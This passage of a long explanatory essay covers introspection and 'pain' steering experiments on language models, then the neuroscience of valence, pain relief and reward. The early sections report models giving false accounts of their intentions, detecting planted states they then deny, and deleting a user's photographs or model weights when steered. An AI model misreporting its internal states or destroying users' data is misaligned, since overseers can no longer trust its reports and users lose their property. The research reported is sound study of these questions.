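At the best strength and in the best layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted word in about 20 per cent of trials. In one failed trial, where the planted word was "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect anything. Adding the patterns also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

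Lindsey also showed that experimenters can make a model give a false account of its own intentions. When they inserted the word "bread" into one of its answers, the model described the word as an accident. But if they had also planted the pattern for bread in its activity before that answer, it described the word as intended. The model seems to have checked its earlier internal state and got a false result because the experimenters had altered it.

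Lindsey set four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and the dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, not just put the state into words. This last condition is the closest to Rosenthal's theory, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it. A planted "dust" pattern could make a model say "dust" directly, but to answer "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, the model apparently has to register that something is unusual.

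Ruling out inference from the text is important because people can know their own states without observing their own behavior. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself walk to the fridge, and other people can't know it that way. By contrast, a language model can sometimes work out its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, but a different model can work it out equally well from the same text.

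Later experiments have had mixed results. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that planting a pattern in small models raised the probability of "yes" equally for the question about injected thoughts and for factual questions whose answer was "no". Those models had simply become more inclined to agree. That explanation doesn't fit Lindsey's results or those of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026), which found that larger open models detected planted patterns at moderate rates with no false alarms. The same paper found that noticing a planted pattern and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms.

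In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts and found that models detect an anomaly more readily than they identify it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that a system that only detects anomalies would pass many of these tests. They therefore compare tampering with a model's hidden activity with matched tampering with its input text. A model that only detects anomalies should flag both, while one that introspects should pick out the tampering with its activity.

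A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found that a model said it had no planted concept even though its middle layers showed signs of detecting one, which weakened in the final layers. Macar and colleagues increased detection by 53 per cent by removing the activity that makes models refuse requests. Training can evidently teach a model to answer "no" to such questions regardless of what it has detected.

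### Planting pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a pattern that stands for pain, which is a feeling rather than a topic like "dust" or "ocean". They wrote 200 sentences, half of them about physical pain, grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. The rest were about related things, such as fear, bad news or the weight of a blanket. In each of 25 models, they found a pain pattern by subtracting the average activity for the second half from the average for the first and removing variation found among the painless sentences. Sentences about injuries that didn't hurt matched the pattern less well than sentences about pain.

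When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pattern to specially trained models, the models chose buttons that would delete a user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with at most 5 per cent without it. They did so even when pressing the buttons brought no relief. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pattern mainly disrupts the avoidance of harm. This is not much like the role of pain in animals, which work to escape it.

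Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, planted the same kind of pattern and tested whether models could report it. Ferrara gave three open models 120 ordinary tasks each, with the pattern active while the model read the task and wrote its answer. The model then had to say whether anything had changed and choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. Because the pattern could affect the wording of the answer, Ferrara also asked after the model had reread the same text without the pattern.

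The models almost never named the pain. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never did so in 2,880 trials with the pain pattern, though half of the trials used a version trained not to deny having feelings. Ferrara then kept the pattern active while the models answered the question. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, the models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials. At a higher strength, a smaller model, Llama, named pain in 38 per cent of its reports about itself. But it also named pain in 38 per cent of its judgements of a neutral passage written by someone else, so the pattern was affecting whatever it wrote.

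The state was still present just before the models gave their reports. At that point, a simple statistical classifier could tell the pain pattern from the sadness pattern in their activity with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The pattern also changed what the models did. When offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain pattern and in 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness pattern.

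The models may have had some reason not to call the state pain. In an early check on Llama, the pattern produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. Still, "pain" being a poor label can't explain the whole result, because the models mostly said nothing had changed.

It is also unclear whose pain the pattern represents. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites evidence that patterns for emotions follow the feelings of any character in a text, not only the model's. Ferrara found that the pain pattern responded about twice as strongly to sentences about "my" pain as to sentences about someone else's. But in the later layers, insults aimed at a coworker or the user activated it more than the same insults aimed at the model. Under a self-monitoring theory, the model must represent the state as its own, and these results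 don't establish that it does.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found a result similar to that of the drinks experiment. Their models wrote short passages about two meaningless places with names like "Zone K7". Each model then processed the finished text again, with the words unchanged, while the experimenters added a pleasant or unpleasant pattern during the passages about one of the places. They switched the pattern off before the model chose where to continue. In five of the seven models, the choice shifted clearly towards places paired with the pleasant pattern and away from those paired with the unpleasant one.

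One model could also use a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its activity. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns when the adjustment was strongly unpleasant, 7 per cent when it was random, and 4 to 5 per cent when it was pleasant. On one turn when it used the tool, it also wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

This looks like an animal escaping from something it dislikes, but Berg and Kaiser also found that planting the pattern in passages about visits by someone called Maya moved the model's own choice just as much. The models seem instead to have stored the pattern as a fact about the place, much as a person might learn from a friend's experience that a restaurant is bad. Berg and Kaiser accept that none of this establishes that the models experience anything.

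Ferrara's last test shows why better detection also wouldn't settle whether a system knows that what it detects is a feeling. After a small amount of extra training on 80 tasks, the models correctly named the planted state in all 40 new tasks, although the text gave them no clue. But when Ferrara planted sadness in a Qwen model trained on pain and several other states, but not sadness, it called the sadness pain every time, because it had learned which word went with which pattern.

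On a simple self-monitoring theory, this training might have turned an unfelt state into a felt one. More likely, the model learned to detect and name the state, and the training did not change whether there was anything to feel. By the same reasoning, the untrained models' failure to report feelings is poor evidence that they felt nothing, since a baby with colic can't report its pain either.

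## Whether the brain has one signal for good and bad

If valence is a single number, such as −10 for a bad burn and +10 for a good meal, then pain and pleasure are opposite ends of the same scale. But the brain could have one system for good things and another for bad things, or many systems with little in common.

"One signal" could mean three things. Pains and pleasures might share a scale, which would let the brain compare any two of them. They might share a network of brain areas. Or they might share a cause, a process whose removal would end all pleasantness and unpleasantness but leave people able to see, hear and feel touch. This definition of a shared cause excludes things like the brain's blood supply, because losing it would also end sight, hearing and touch.

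A shared scale is the easiest of the three to establish, but it doesn't imply the other two. Suppose one group of cells fires more for good things and another fires more for bad things, and the brain compares options by subtracting each one's bad score from its good score. A mild curry scores 6 for good and 0 for bad, and a very hot one scores 9 and 4, so the totals are 6 and 5 and the brain chooses the mild curry. A brain with a single signal that carried only those totals would make the same choice, so we couldn't tell the two brains apart from their choices alone.

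Even if the same brain network responds to good and bad things, that wouldn't establish that the responses have a common cause. A voxel, the smallest unit of a brain scan, usually contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. If cells that respond to good things lie beside cells that respond to bad things, the scan will show the same area responding to both, even if one group could stop working without affecting the other.

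### Comparing a film with a meal

According to Barlassina's summary, Carruthers thinks that valence is one kind of thing partly because of how people make choices. If people choose between a film and a restaurant by comparing how pleasant each seems when they imagine it, the pleasures of watching and eating must have something in common that the brain can compare. People can also weigh good against bad, as when they accept a painful electric shock for money.

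Carruthers thinks good and bad are separate quantities that the brain can compare for size, much as we can compare the height of a tower with the depth of a well. He prefers to call valence a common scale, not a common currency, because he doesn't think the two lie on one line with zero in the middle. He accepts that the brain networks for them are largely distinct. On his simplified map, pleasantness mostly involves the ventral striatum and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. Unpleasantness mostly involves the amygdala, the front of the insula and different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex.

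### What brain scans show

The usual evidence for a shared network comes from studies of how people value different things. In 2013 Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined 206 imaging studies. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low behind the forehead) rose with how much people valued an outcome, whether it was money or something like food. Barlassina adds that the network responds to things people see and touch, and to pleasures they only imagine.

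Barlassina also includes the front of the insula and the dorsomedial cortex in this network. But Bartra and colleagues found that activity in these areas sometimes rose with value and sometimes fell, perhaps because very good and very bad outcomes both activate them. Activity in such an area may reflect how important an outcome is, not whether it is good or bad.

According to *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task*, a later meta-analysis compared three possibilities: a single system whose activity rises for pleasant feelings and falls for unpleasant ones, two independent systems, and a flexible set of areas that are involved in both. The results clearly favoured the flexible set, which included the insula, amygdala and ventral striatum. But here too, arousal might explain some of the overlap, as the researchers accepted.

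Some individual studies have found more separation between the brain's responses to good and bad. *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion* describes an experiment in which people felt a pleasant touch, a neutral touch or a painful stylus on the left hand. The pleasant and painful touches activated different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and anterior cingulate. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* reports only one region, in the right parietal lobe, whose activity changed steadily from bad to good. Elsewhere, activity tracked either how good something was or how bad it was. The parietal region also seems to help people represent number lines, so it may have been tracking position on any scale.

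Newer studies look for patterns of activity across many voxels. Čeko, Kragel and colleagues (2022), in *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, exposed people to painful pressure, painful heat, and nasty sounds and pictures, each at four strengths. They found one pattern that tracked unpleasantness across all four types, and others specific to a single type. This is good evidence that different kinds of unpleasantness share some brain activity, but the study did not include pleasure.

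Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, scanned 58 people during lasting pleasure, from chocolate, and lasting pain, from capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot. They trained one statistical model to predict how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was, and another to predict how intense it was, regardless of whether it was good or bad. The models relied on different voxels, often in the same brain areas, and both also worked on a separate group of 62 people. In the institute's announcement, published by Medical Xpress (2024), the first author concludes that pain and pleasure "share the same underlying emotional information on pleasantness and unpleasantness".

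That conclusion is reasonable if it means that a single model can place both experiences on one scale, but it doesn't follow that the brain has a single signal. Such a model adds up the activity of many voxels, giving some positive weights and others negative weights. If some voxels responded to the chocolate and others to the capsaicin, the model could subtract one set from the other and predict valence well, even if nothing in the brain did that subtraction.

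### Paracetamol and hurt feelings

A drug that weakened every pain and every pleasure would be better evidence for a common cause. Carruthers suggests that paracetamol (acetaminophen) comes close, and cites two studies.

DeWall, MacDonald and colleagues (2010), in *Acetaminophen Reduces Social Pain*, tested whether acetaminophen (paracetamol) eases the pain of rejection. For three weeks, 62 students took either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol a day or a placebo, and every evening they rated how hurt their feelings had been. The two groups started out about the same. By day 21 the paracetamol group reported less hurt, by 0.76 standard deviations, which is a fairly large difference. But the most direct test, whether hurt feelings declined faster on paracetamol than on placebo, was only marginally significant. The drug had no effect on how happy or content the students felt, so this study doesn't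 support the idea that it dulls pleasure.

In a second experiment, 25 students took 2,000 milligrams of paracetamol a day or a placebo for three weeks, and then played a computer game of catch in a scanner. The other players, who were really a program, stopped throwing them the ball. Students on paracetamol had less activity in the front of the insula and in the dorsal anterior cingulate, two areas often linked to the unpleasantness of pain, but they said they were just as upset as the placebo group. In Labek and Viviani's *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion* (2024), some of the areas usually linked to being left out of this game were also active, though less so, when nobody left the participants out, which makes such scans harder still to interpret.

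DeWall's experiments suggest that a known painkiller may also reduce hurt feelings. Neither experiment measured physical pain, so they are not evidence that the drug reduced both kinds of pain in the same people.

The evidence about pleasure comes from Durso, Luttrell and Way (2014), in *Over-the-Counter Relief from Pains and Pleasures Alike*. They gave students a single dose of 1,000 milligrams or a placebo and waited an hour. The students then rated 40 photographs from −5 for extremely negative to +5 for extremely positive. Durso and colleagues ran the experiment twice and combined the results from 158 people:

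| Photographs | Placebo | Paracetamol |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely unpleasant | −3.75 | −3.35 |
| Extremely pleasant | +3.19 | +2.59 |

The drug accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how extreme people's ratings were. In the second experiment, the students also judged how much blue each picture contained, and paracetamol made no difference to those judgements. This suggests the drug had not simply made people avoid the ends of the scale. Emotional reactions were weaker too. In the published version, which had slightly larger samples, the average reaction to the most emotional photographs was 5.85 on paracetamol and 6.76 on placebo, according to Pharmacy Magazine.

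A common cause would explain these results, but the drug may instead have made people less aroused in general. That would weaken reactions to both good and bad pictures even if the brain processed them separately. Lee and colleagues' finding that valence and intensity depend on different voxels makes this a serious possibility. The drug also came nowhere near removing valence, since the students kept nearly 90 per cent of their reaction to the worst pictures and over 80 per cent of their reaction to the best.

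Two other studies looked for the effect in brain or heart activity and did not find it. Garrison, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing*, gave 173 students the same dose or a placebo and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Among the 143 with usable data for the picture task, paracetamol did not change the brain's normal response to emotional pictures. Hofman, Wieser and van der Veen (2021), in *Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses to social rejection*, found no effect on the heart or brain in 72 students. However, students on placebo gradually came to expect fewer people to accept them, while those on paracetamol stayed optimistic. *Social pain*, a review of treatments, reports that all the paracetamol studies found less social pain, but it includes Hofman's experiment because of those predictions.

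Paracetamol's effect may also depend on the feeling. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a trial in which the drug made blasts of noise less unpleasant. In *A Social Analgesic?*, people on paracetamol took less pleasure in other people's good fortune, but their own general mood was no different. Yerman and Barclay (2026), in *Behavioral Consequences of Blunting Fear With Acetaminophen*, had 260 people walk along a plank at a great height in virtual reality. The drug affected how fast they walked, but some of the other predicted effects were not significant. *Acetaminophen Potentiates Fear Processing* argues that paracetamol can make fear stronger. On balance, the drug may slightly blunt some feelings, but there is little reason to think it acts on a single source of all of them.

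### Cells for good news and bad news

Animal experiments can separate signals that brain scans and drugs mix together. In *Complexity and Competition in Appetitive and Aversive Neural Circuits* (2012), Barberini, Morrison and colleagues recorded from individual cells while monkeys learned that one abstract picture came before a drink of water and another before a puff of air in the face. In both the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, some cells fired more for the picture that predicted water and others for the one that predicted the puff. When the experimenters swapped the outcomes without warning, the cells changed their responses within a few trials, which showed that they were responding to what the picture predicted rather than how it looked.

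The two groups of cells also learned at different speeds. Bad-news cells adapted faster in the amygdala than in the orbitofrontal cortex, while good-news cells adapted faster in the orbitofrontal cortex. This would be odd if both groups were passing on one signal. A scanner would have shown both areas responding to both outcomes, so a scan can easily miss separate signals within a shared network.

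Good and bad news often push behaviour in opposite directions, but both can also make an animal more alert. Barberini and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the brain has two systems that simply oppose each other.

In 2019 Gregory Corder and colleagues used a miniature microscope to watch the amygdalas of freely moving mice and found a group of cells that responded to painful stimuli. When they silenced these cells, the mice still detected the stimuli and pulled their paws away, but they tended the paw less and made less effort to escape. Their anxiety and their response to rewards stayed the same. The cells were also involved after a nerve injury, when a light touch began to activate them and the mice treated it as painful.

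Experimenters can therefore remove much of what seems to be the unpleasantness of a mouse's pain without affecting its interest in rewards. This is strong evidence that these amygdala cells are not the source of all valence. There could still be a common signal further along, because the cells might send signals about pain to a system that also receives signals about food. Disabling them would then block the response to pain but not the response to food. Mice also can't say how they feel, so the experiment directly shows only that they tried less hard to protect themselves.

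### Wanting without liking

Pleasure also divides into parts. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains with electricity, and later experiments showed that they would continue until exhausted. Becker, Bräscher and colleagues (2019) explain in *The role of hedonics in the Human Affectome* that this work gave dopamine its reputation as the "happy hormone". People naturally assumed that the rats pressed the lever because it felt good.

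Kent Berridge and others showed that wanting and liking can vary separately. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and the researchers used these reactions to measure liking. Mice bred to have extra dopamine work harder for a sweet reward but show no more signs of enjoying it. A drug that stimulates dopamine signalling in parts of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, makes rats want a reward more but not like it more. Drugs that act on the brain's opioid system can increase both wanting and liking, but only in certain small "hot-spots". In nearby "cold-spots", the same drugs reduce liking.

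These results are a problem for inferring a single signal for good and bad from choice. If a rat works harder for sugar, its brain has given sugar a higher value in some sense, but the sugar need not taste any better to it. The quantity the brain uses to rank options may differ from the one that makes them pleasant, so even a perfect common scale for choice might not measure pleasure.

The evidence doesn't support two fixed systems for good and bad either, because the same patch of a rat's brain can contribute to seeking food in one setting and to fear in another. In one part of the nucleus accumbens, stimulation near the front makes rats eat and stimulation near the back makes them afraid, with a mixed zone in between. Bright light and loud music expand the fearful zone, while a quiet, familiar home shrinks it. Damage to a hot-spot in the ventral pallidum, which is connected to the accumbens,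 can also make rats react to sugar with disgust.

Becker and colleagues report that nobody has identified a circuit for displeasure as well defined as the one for reward. The unpleasantness of pain and that of breathlessness seem to involve some of the same brain areas, which may be a sign that such a circuit exists. The outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex also responds to unpleasant outcomes, but its response may be a signal to start escaping rather than the displeasure itself.

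### Enjoying a painful curry

The two imaginary brains choosing a curry would behave alike, but they might have different feelings. A brain with separate scores could find the hot curry very pleasant and fairly unpleasant at once, with 9 for good and 4 for bad. A brain that kept only the net score of 5 could not distinguish this from a mild pleasure with nothing unpleasant in it.

Mixed feelings seem to be common. In *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, Bain and Brady (2014) ask whether an experience can be both pleasant and unpleasant, as an object can be both red and cube-shaped, or whether the two exclude each other, like being red all over and green all over. When someone with sensitive teeth eats ice cream, the case is straightforward, because the cold hurts, the taste is pleasant, and the person merely puts up with the pain. But people who love painfully hot curries seem to enjoy the burn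 itself.

This can be explained without saying that one experience is both pleasant and unpleasant. The burn might be a means to some other pleasure, such as the euphoria that can follow when pain releases endorphins, the body's own opioids. Or the person's attention might switch quickly between the pain and the flavour. In 2001 Jeff Larsen and colleagues asked people whether they felt happy and sad, either before or after they watched *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy set partly in a concentration camp. About 10 per cent of those asked before the film said they felt both, compared with 44 per cent of those asked afterwards. This result doesn't rule out fast switching, since an answer on a questionnaire may cover several moments.

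Many experiments could not have detected a mixture of positive and negative feelings. Students in Durso's study rated each picture on a single scale from negative to positive, so someone who found a picture both delightful and upsetting had to give it one number.

*The importance of context* found that volunteers rated a moderately painful stimulus as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain. A single scale from unpleasant to pleasant easily explains this if its zero point depends on expectations, but separate systems for pleasure and displeasure could produce the same rating if relief added some pleasure and reduced the displeasure. The study's brain scans fit the two-system explanation at least as well, because activity fell in areas linked to pain and rose in an area linked to value.

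### Whether unpleasantness is one kind of thing

Even setting pleasure aside, unpleasantness may not be a single kind of thing. Bain and Brady report that many philosophers find no felt quality that all unpleasant experiences share, while others insist there obviously is one. Introspection is therefore unlikely to settle the matter.

In *The Complex Reality of Pain* (2020), the philosopher Jennifer Corns uses scientific evidence to argue that many mechanisms contribute to pain and that they combine differently on different occasions. On this view, "pain" is a useful word in everyday life, but pains don't have enough in common for scientists to explain or predict them as a group. If this is right, a similar argument may apply to unpleasantness. The unpleasantness of nausea, a cut and loneliness would share a name and a tendency to be unwelcome, but no single mechanism.

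Čeko and colleagues' results are a reason not to go that far. The pattern they found tracks unpleasantness across heat, pressure, sounds and pictures, which is the sort of shared feature that would let scientists generalise. They also found patterns specific to each type, so Corns may still be right about much of what makes one bad experience different from another. But the experiment didn't include nausea or loneliness, the cases where it is least safe to assume a common mechanism.

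### Which theories need one signal

Theories that identify valence with one computed quantity depend most on the brain having a single signal for good and bad, but that signal doesn't have to come from a single type of cell. One group of cells could represent values above zero and another values below it. Mixed feelings are a greater difficulty, because a prediction error cannot be positive and negative at once. Joffily and Coricelli could say that an experience is pleasant at one level of prediction and unpleasant at another, and Balduzzi's formula adds up contributions from separate signals. But if people can feel the separate contributions, the total is only part of how good or bad they feel.

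Byrnes's account fits the animal evidence better because it already separates the pleasure signal from the value signal that guides choice. But it still has only one pleasure signal, so it can explain the curry only as switching or some average.

Carruthers's evaluativism requires only that goodness and badness share a scale. Since he thinks the brain represents them as separate quantities, he can accept distinct networks, the monkeys' two groups of cells and real mixed feelings. Reflexive imperativism also requires only that the brain can compare the strengths of commands. But if eating the hot curry is a single experience that is both pleasant and unpleasant, then on this theory the experience commands both more and less of itself. Barlassina and Hayward would probably have to assign the two commands to different parts of the experience.

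For functionalists, different mechanisms can produce the same kind of feeling if they play the same role. Whether the brain has one signal matters more to a psychofunctionalist such as Aydede, because psychofunctionalism leaves it to science to find the role. If nausea and burns turned out to have very different roles, "unpleasantness" would name several things. Solms almost expects variety, because on his theory an animal's needs have to stay separate, although the animal still needs some way to rank them. Rosenthal's theory is compatible with one signal or many, because the higher-order thought only has to represent whatever state the person is in.

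## How pain turns down pleasure, and what that protects

If the brain represents good and bad as separate quantities, it could subtract one from the other, but one could also weaken the other. Suppose a rat with an injured paw smells sugar across the room. Its brain might weigh the pain of walking against the full value of the sugar, or the pain might also make the sugar less attractive, or even make it taste less sweet. In 2008 the neuroscientists Siri Leknes and Irene Tracey reviewed research on pain and reward and argued that pain does make rewards less pleasant. In their view, this stops an injured animal from pursuing rewards so that it can protect itself.

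### Fields's model

Leknes and Tracey took the idea from a model by the neurologist Howard Fields. Fields proposed that the brain constantly and unconsciously decides whether to respond to a pain or to something else. The decision depends on the state of the body, what the senses detect, and any threats or rewards that may be coming. His main rule is that anything potentially more important for survival than the pain should reduce the pain. An athlete who is about to win may not notice an injury until the match is over, and an animal with a hurt leg has a better chance of escaping a predator if it doesn't limp.

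The brain can reduce pain in this way through a pathway that runs down to the spinal cord. The prefrontal cortex, hypothalamus and amygdala connect to a brainstem system that raises or lowers the activity of the spinal cord cells that pass on injury signals. Both opioid drugs and the brain's own opioids act on this system. In experiments on people or animals, pleasant smells, pictures, music, tasty food and sex have all reduced pain, and naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, has reversed some of these effects. Threats can also reduce pain through this system. When mice detect a cue they have learned to fear, cells that run from the periaqueductal grey to the lower brainstem help suppress their responses to pain.

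Leknes and Tracey applied the same rule to pleasure. Anything more important than a reward, whether a threat or a better reward, should make that reward less pleasant. When a pain and a reward occur together, the more important one can therefore suppress the other.

To know whether to turn down pain or pleasure, the brain must already have worked out which matters more. It could then act on the answer without suppressing either, but suppression may make the decision easier to carry out. Seymour, Crook and Chen, in *Post-injury pain and behaviour*, suggest that pain relief during danger prevents movements caused by pain from interfering with escape. Turning down pleasure could help in a similar way after an injury. A wound may take weeks to heal, and the animal will come across many rewards in that time. If its brain has made them all less appealing, the animal is less likely to be tempted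 by any one.

### Subtracting the pain or shrinking the reward

Suppose an injured animal values food at 10, rest at 3, and the pain of getting the food at −4. If its brain only subtracts the pain, the food is worth 10 − 4 = 6, more than rest. If the pain also halves the reward, the food is worth 10 ÷ 2 − 4 = 1, less than rest.

This one choice wouldn't show which calculation the animal's brain uses. An animal that rests may have halved the reward, or it may only have subtracted a larger amount, such as 9. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to vary the food's value. If it rises from 10 to 14, an animal that only subtracts 4 values the option at 10 instead of 6. An animal that also halves the reward values the option at 3 instead of 1, which only makes it as good as resting. Pain that shrinks rewards should therefore make an animal respond less when the reward improves.

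The two calculations also protect the animal in different situations. Subtraction discourages only actions that hurt. But an injured animal is slower and easier to catch even when it can move without pain, and it may need its energy for healing. Suppose rest is worth 3 and the animal could reach food worth 5 without pain. With subtraction alone, the food keeps its full value and the animal goes to get it. If lasting pain halves every reward, the food is worth 2.5 and the animal stays where it is.

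### Trading pain for money

In 2009 Deborah Talmi and colleagues tested whether people make the first calculation or the second. They analysed the choices and brain scans of 18 people, who started with £20 and could gain or lose up to 57 pence at a time. On each trial a person saw the sum at stake and chose between two faces, one of which produced an outcome 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. The outcome was always the money together with an electrical stimulus to the hand. For one pair of faces the stimulus was a faint touch, and for the other it was the strongest pain the person could tolerate without distress. Someone offered 40 pence in a pain trial could therefore choose a high chance of both the money and the pain, or a low chance of both.

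If people only subtract the pain, they should need more money before they choose the likelier face, but each extra penny should affect their choice as much as it does in touch trials. If pain also reduces how much they value the money, each extra penny should affect their choice less.

Talmi and colleagues compared statistical models of the choices using a score that is lower for better models and penalises complicated ones. A model without pain scored 4,128, and one that subtracted pain scored 3,851. Letting pain also reduce the effect of money only lowered the score to 3,841, so most of the improvement came from subtraction. Eleven of the 18 participants became less sensitive to money when pain was involved, while the other seven only wanted more money.

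The scans were consistent with this. In touch trials, activity in the ventral striatum and part of the anterior cingulate rose with the amount of money people could expect, and fell when they missed out. In pain trials this relationship was weaker. Talmi and colleagues found this in a follow-up analysis, which they called exploratory and said needed replication.

People might also respond less to money under the threat of pain because they are distracted and choose less consistently. This would weaken their response even if they valued the money as much as ever. Talmi and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the badness of the pain varied randomly from trial to trial, but it fitted the data less well. The brain's weaker response to money is some evidence that people valued it less, but distraction could have weakened that response too.

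The experiment also provides little evidence about pleasure. People made their choices mostly while expecting pain, not while feeling it, and nobody asked them how much they enjoyed winning. The experiment didn't test the other half of Fields's model either, which is that money makes pain less bad. People sweated more in response to the painful stimulus when they gained money with it, which isn't what we would expect if the reward had dulled the pain, although sweating measures arousal rather than pain itself.

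Still, if the result holds up, it bears on whether the brain has one signal for good and bad. For pain to shrink a reward, the brain must represent the reward separately at some stage before combining it with the pain into a total.

### Two systems that inhibit each other

The physiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed in 1967 that the brain has one motivational system for good things and another for bad things, and that each inhibits the other. Anthony Dickinson and Michael Dearing developed the idea in 1979. Some of the evidence came from rabbits that had learned to expect something good after a cue. When experimenters began to follow the cue with a mild shock near the eye, the rabbits' earlier response to it weakened. Responses to a cue for shock also weakened when experimenters began to follow that cue with something good.

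If the two systems inhibit each other, as Konorski proposed, a signal that no shock is coming should quieten the bad system, so that it inhibits the good one less. The signal should then work rather like a signal for food. *Affective Valence Regulates Associative Competition in Pavlovian Conditioning* (2022) tested this in 24 rats. In the first experiment, one cue came just before each shock and another came five seconds after each shock, when the next was still minutes away. The rats froze at the first cue but froze less than usual at the second, which had become a signal of safety. The experimenters then paired each cue with a new one and followed each pair with a food pellet.

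When the rats later encountered the new cues alone, they looked for food less often after the cue that had accompanied the safety signal and more often after the one that had accompanied the danger signal. They had apparently learned less about the cue paired with safety, as if the safety signal had already led them to expect something good. A second experiment added a neutral cue for comparison and found both effects.

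Reward prediction error explains these results well. Suppose the pellet is worth 10. If the safety signal leads the rat to expect +4, the pellet is 6 better than expected. If the danger signal leads the rat to expect −4, the same pellet is 14 better than expected, so the rat learns more about whatever else was present.

This is good evidence that the brain treats safety and food as alike in some way, although they share no sights, smells or tastes. It is weaker evidence that bad things turn down good ones, because the calculation works just as well on a single scale from bad to good. The danger signal also strengthened what the rats learned about food. If danger had simply made the pellet less rewarding, they should have learned less.

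### Dopamine and opioids during lasting pain

A brief pain makes many dopamine cells pause for a moment, but lasting pain seems to have a different effect. Dopamine is always present at a low background level, and rewards and the cues that predict them add short bursts. Leknes and Tracey suggested that prolonged pain or stress raises the background level and so makes the bursts smaller. An injured animal would then respond less to rewards, and they thought this might have evolved to keep it at rest. The bursts also seem to help release the brain's own opioids, so smaller bursts could make the animal more sensitive to pain.

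The evidence for this in people is indirect. Healthy volunteers released more dopamine in the striatum the worse a lasting pain felt, but the scans couldn't distinguish a higher background level from many short bursts. Patients with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, released less dopamine than healthy people when experimenters made a muscle ache, yet they found the ache more painful. This fits the idea that a responsive dopamine system helps relieve pain, but it doesn't show whether the patients' dopamine system changed because of their pain or was different before it began.

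Opioids are a better candidate for changing pleasure itself, because they can affect liking as well as wanting. Morphine acts mainly on mu opioid receptors. Stimulating kappa opioid receptors also reduces pain but feels bad. In rodents with lasting pain, morphine becomes less rewarding, probably because the pain keeps the kappa system active in the nucleus accumbens. The brain may therefore have a way to reduce pain that also reduces pleasure.

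Mice eat less when an injection of weak acid gives them a stomach ache, and morphine restores their appetite. Researchers use this loss of appetite to measure an animal's suffering because it is harder to mistake for a reflex than a paw twitch is. But morphine is poorly suited to testing whether pain reduces pleasure, because it might make food taste better whether or not the mouse is in pain. According to Seymour, Crook and Chen, drugs that act directly on the pain pathways also restore normal behaviour in injured rodents. This makes it more likely that pain caused the change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the food tasted worse.

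### Relief as a reward

Pain makes at least one reward, relief from that pain, much stronger. In *Opponent appetitive-aversive neural processes underlie predictive learning of pain relief*, Seymour, O'Doherty and colleagues studied how people learn to expect this relief. They spread capsaicin on a patch of skin on the left leg of 19 people and warmed it, which produced a steady burning pain like sunburn. They adjusted the temperature for each person, aiming for a pain of about 6 out of 10. Cooling the skin to 20 °C stopped the pain completely, and people rated this as pleasant. One abstract picture was followed by relief half the time, another by worse pain half the time, and a third by no change.

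In a version of the task outside the scanner, 14 people later chose between the pictures. They preferred the picture paired with relief to the neutral one, and the neutral one to the picture paired with worse pain. Only four could say how the pictures related to the changes in pain, so most had learned these preferences without being able to explain them.

Seymour and colleagues explained this learning with a version of the prediction error that measures outcomes against the recent average:

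δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r̄ is the average reward. If the pain has been steady at −6, then r̄ is −6, and another moment of the same pain adds −6 − (−6) = 0. Complete relief adds 0 − (−6) = +6. If relief follows a picture half the time, the forecast after seeing the picture is +3, so the error is +3 when relief arrives and −3 when it doesn't.

Activity in the left amygdala and in part of the midbrain, probably an area rich in dopamine cells, followed this error, so the brain seems to handle relief much as it handles other rewards. Activity in the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex and in the front of the anterior cingulate showed the opposite pattern, rising when the pain was worse than predicted.

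The prediction error was zero while the pain was steady, but people still rated the pain as bad. Its unpleasantness therefore can't come from a prediction error, and the same is true of the fully expected shock. Seymour and colleagues suggest that the brain represents the continuing level of pain separately, perhaps through the background level of dopamine.

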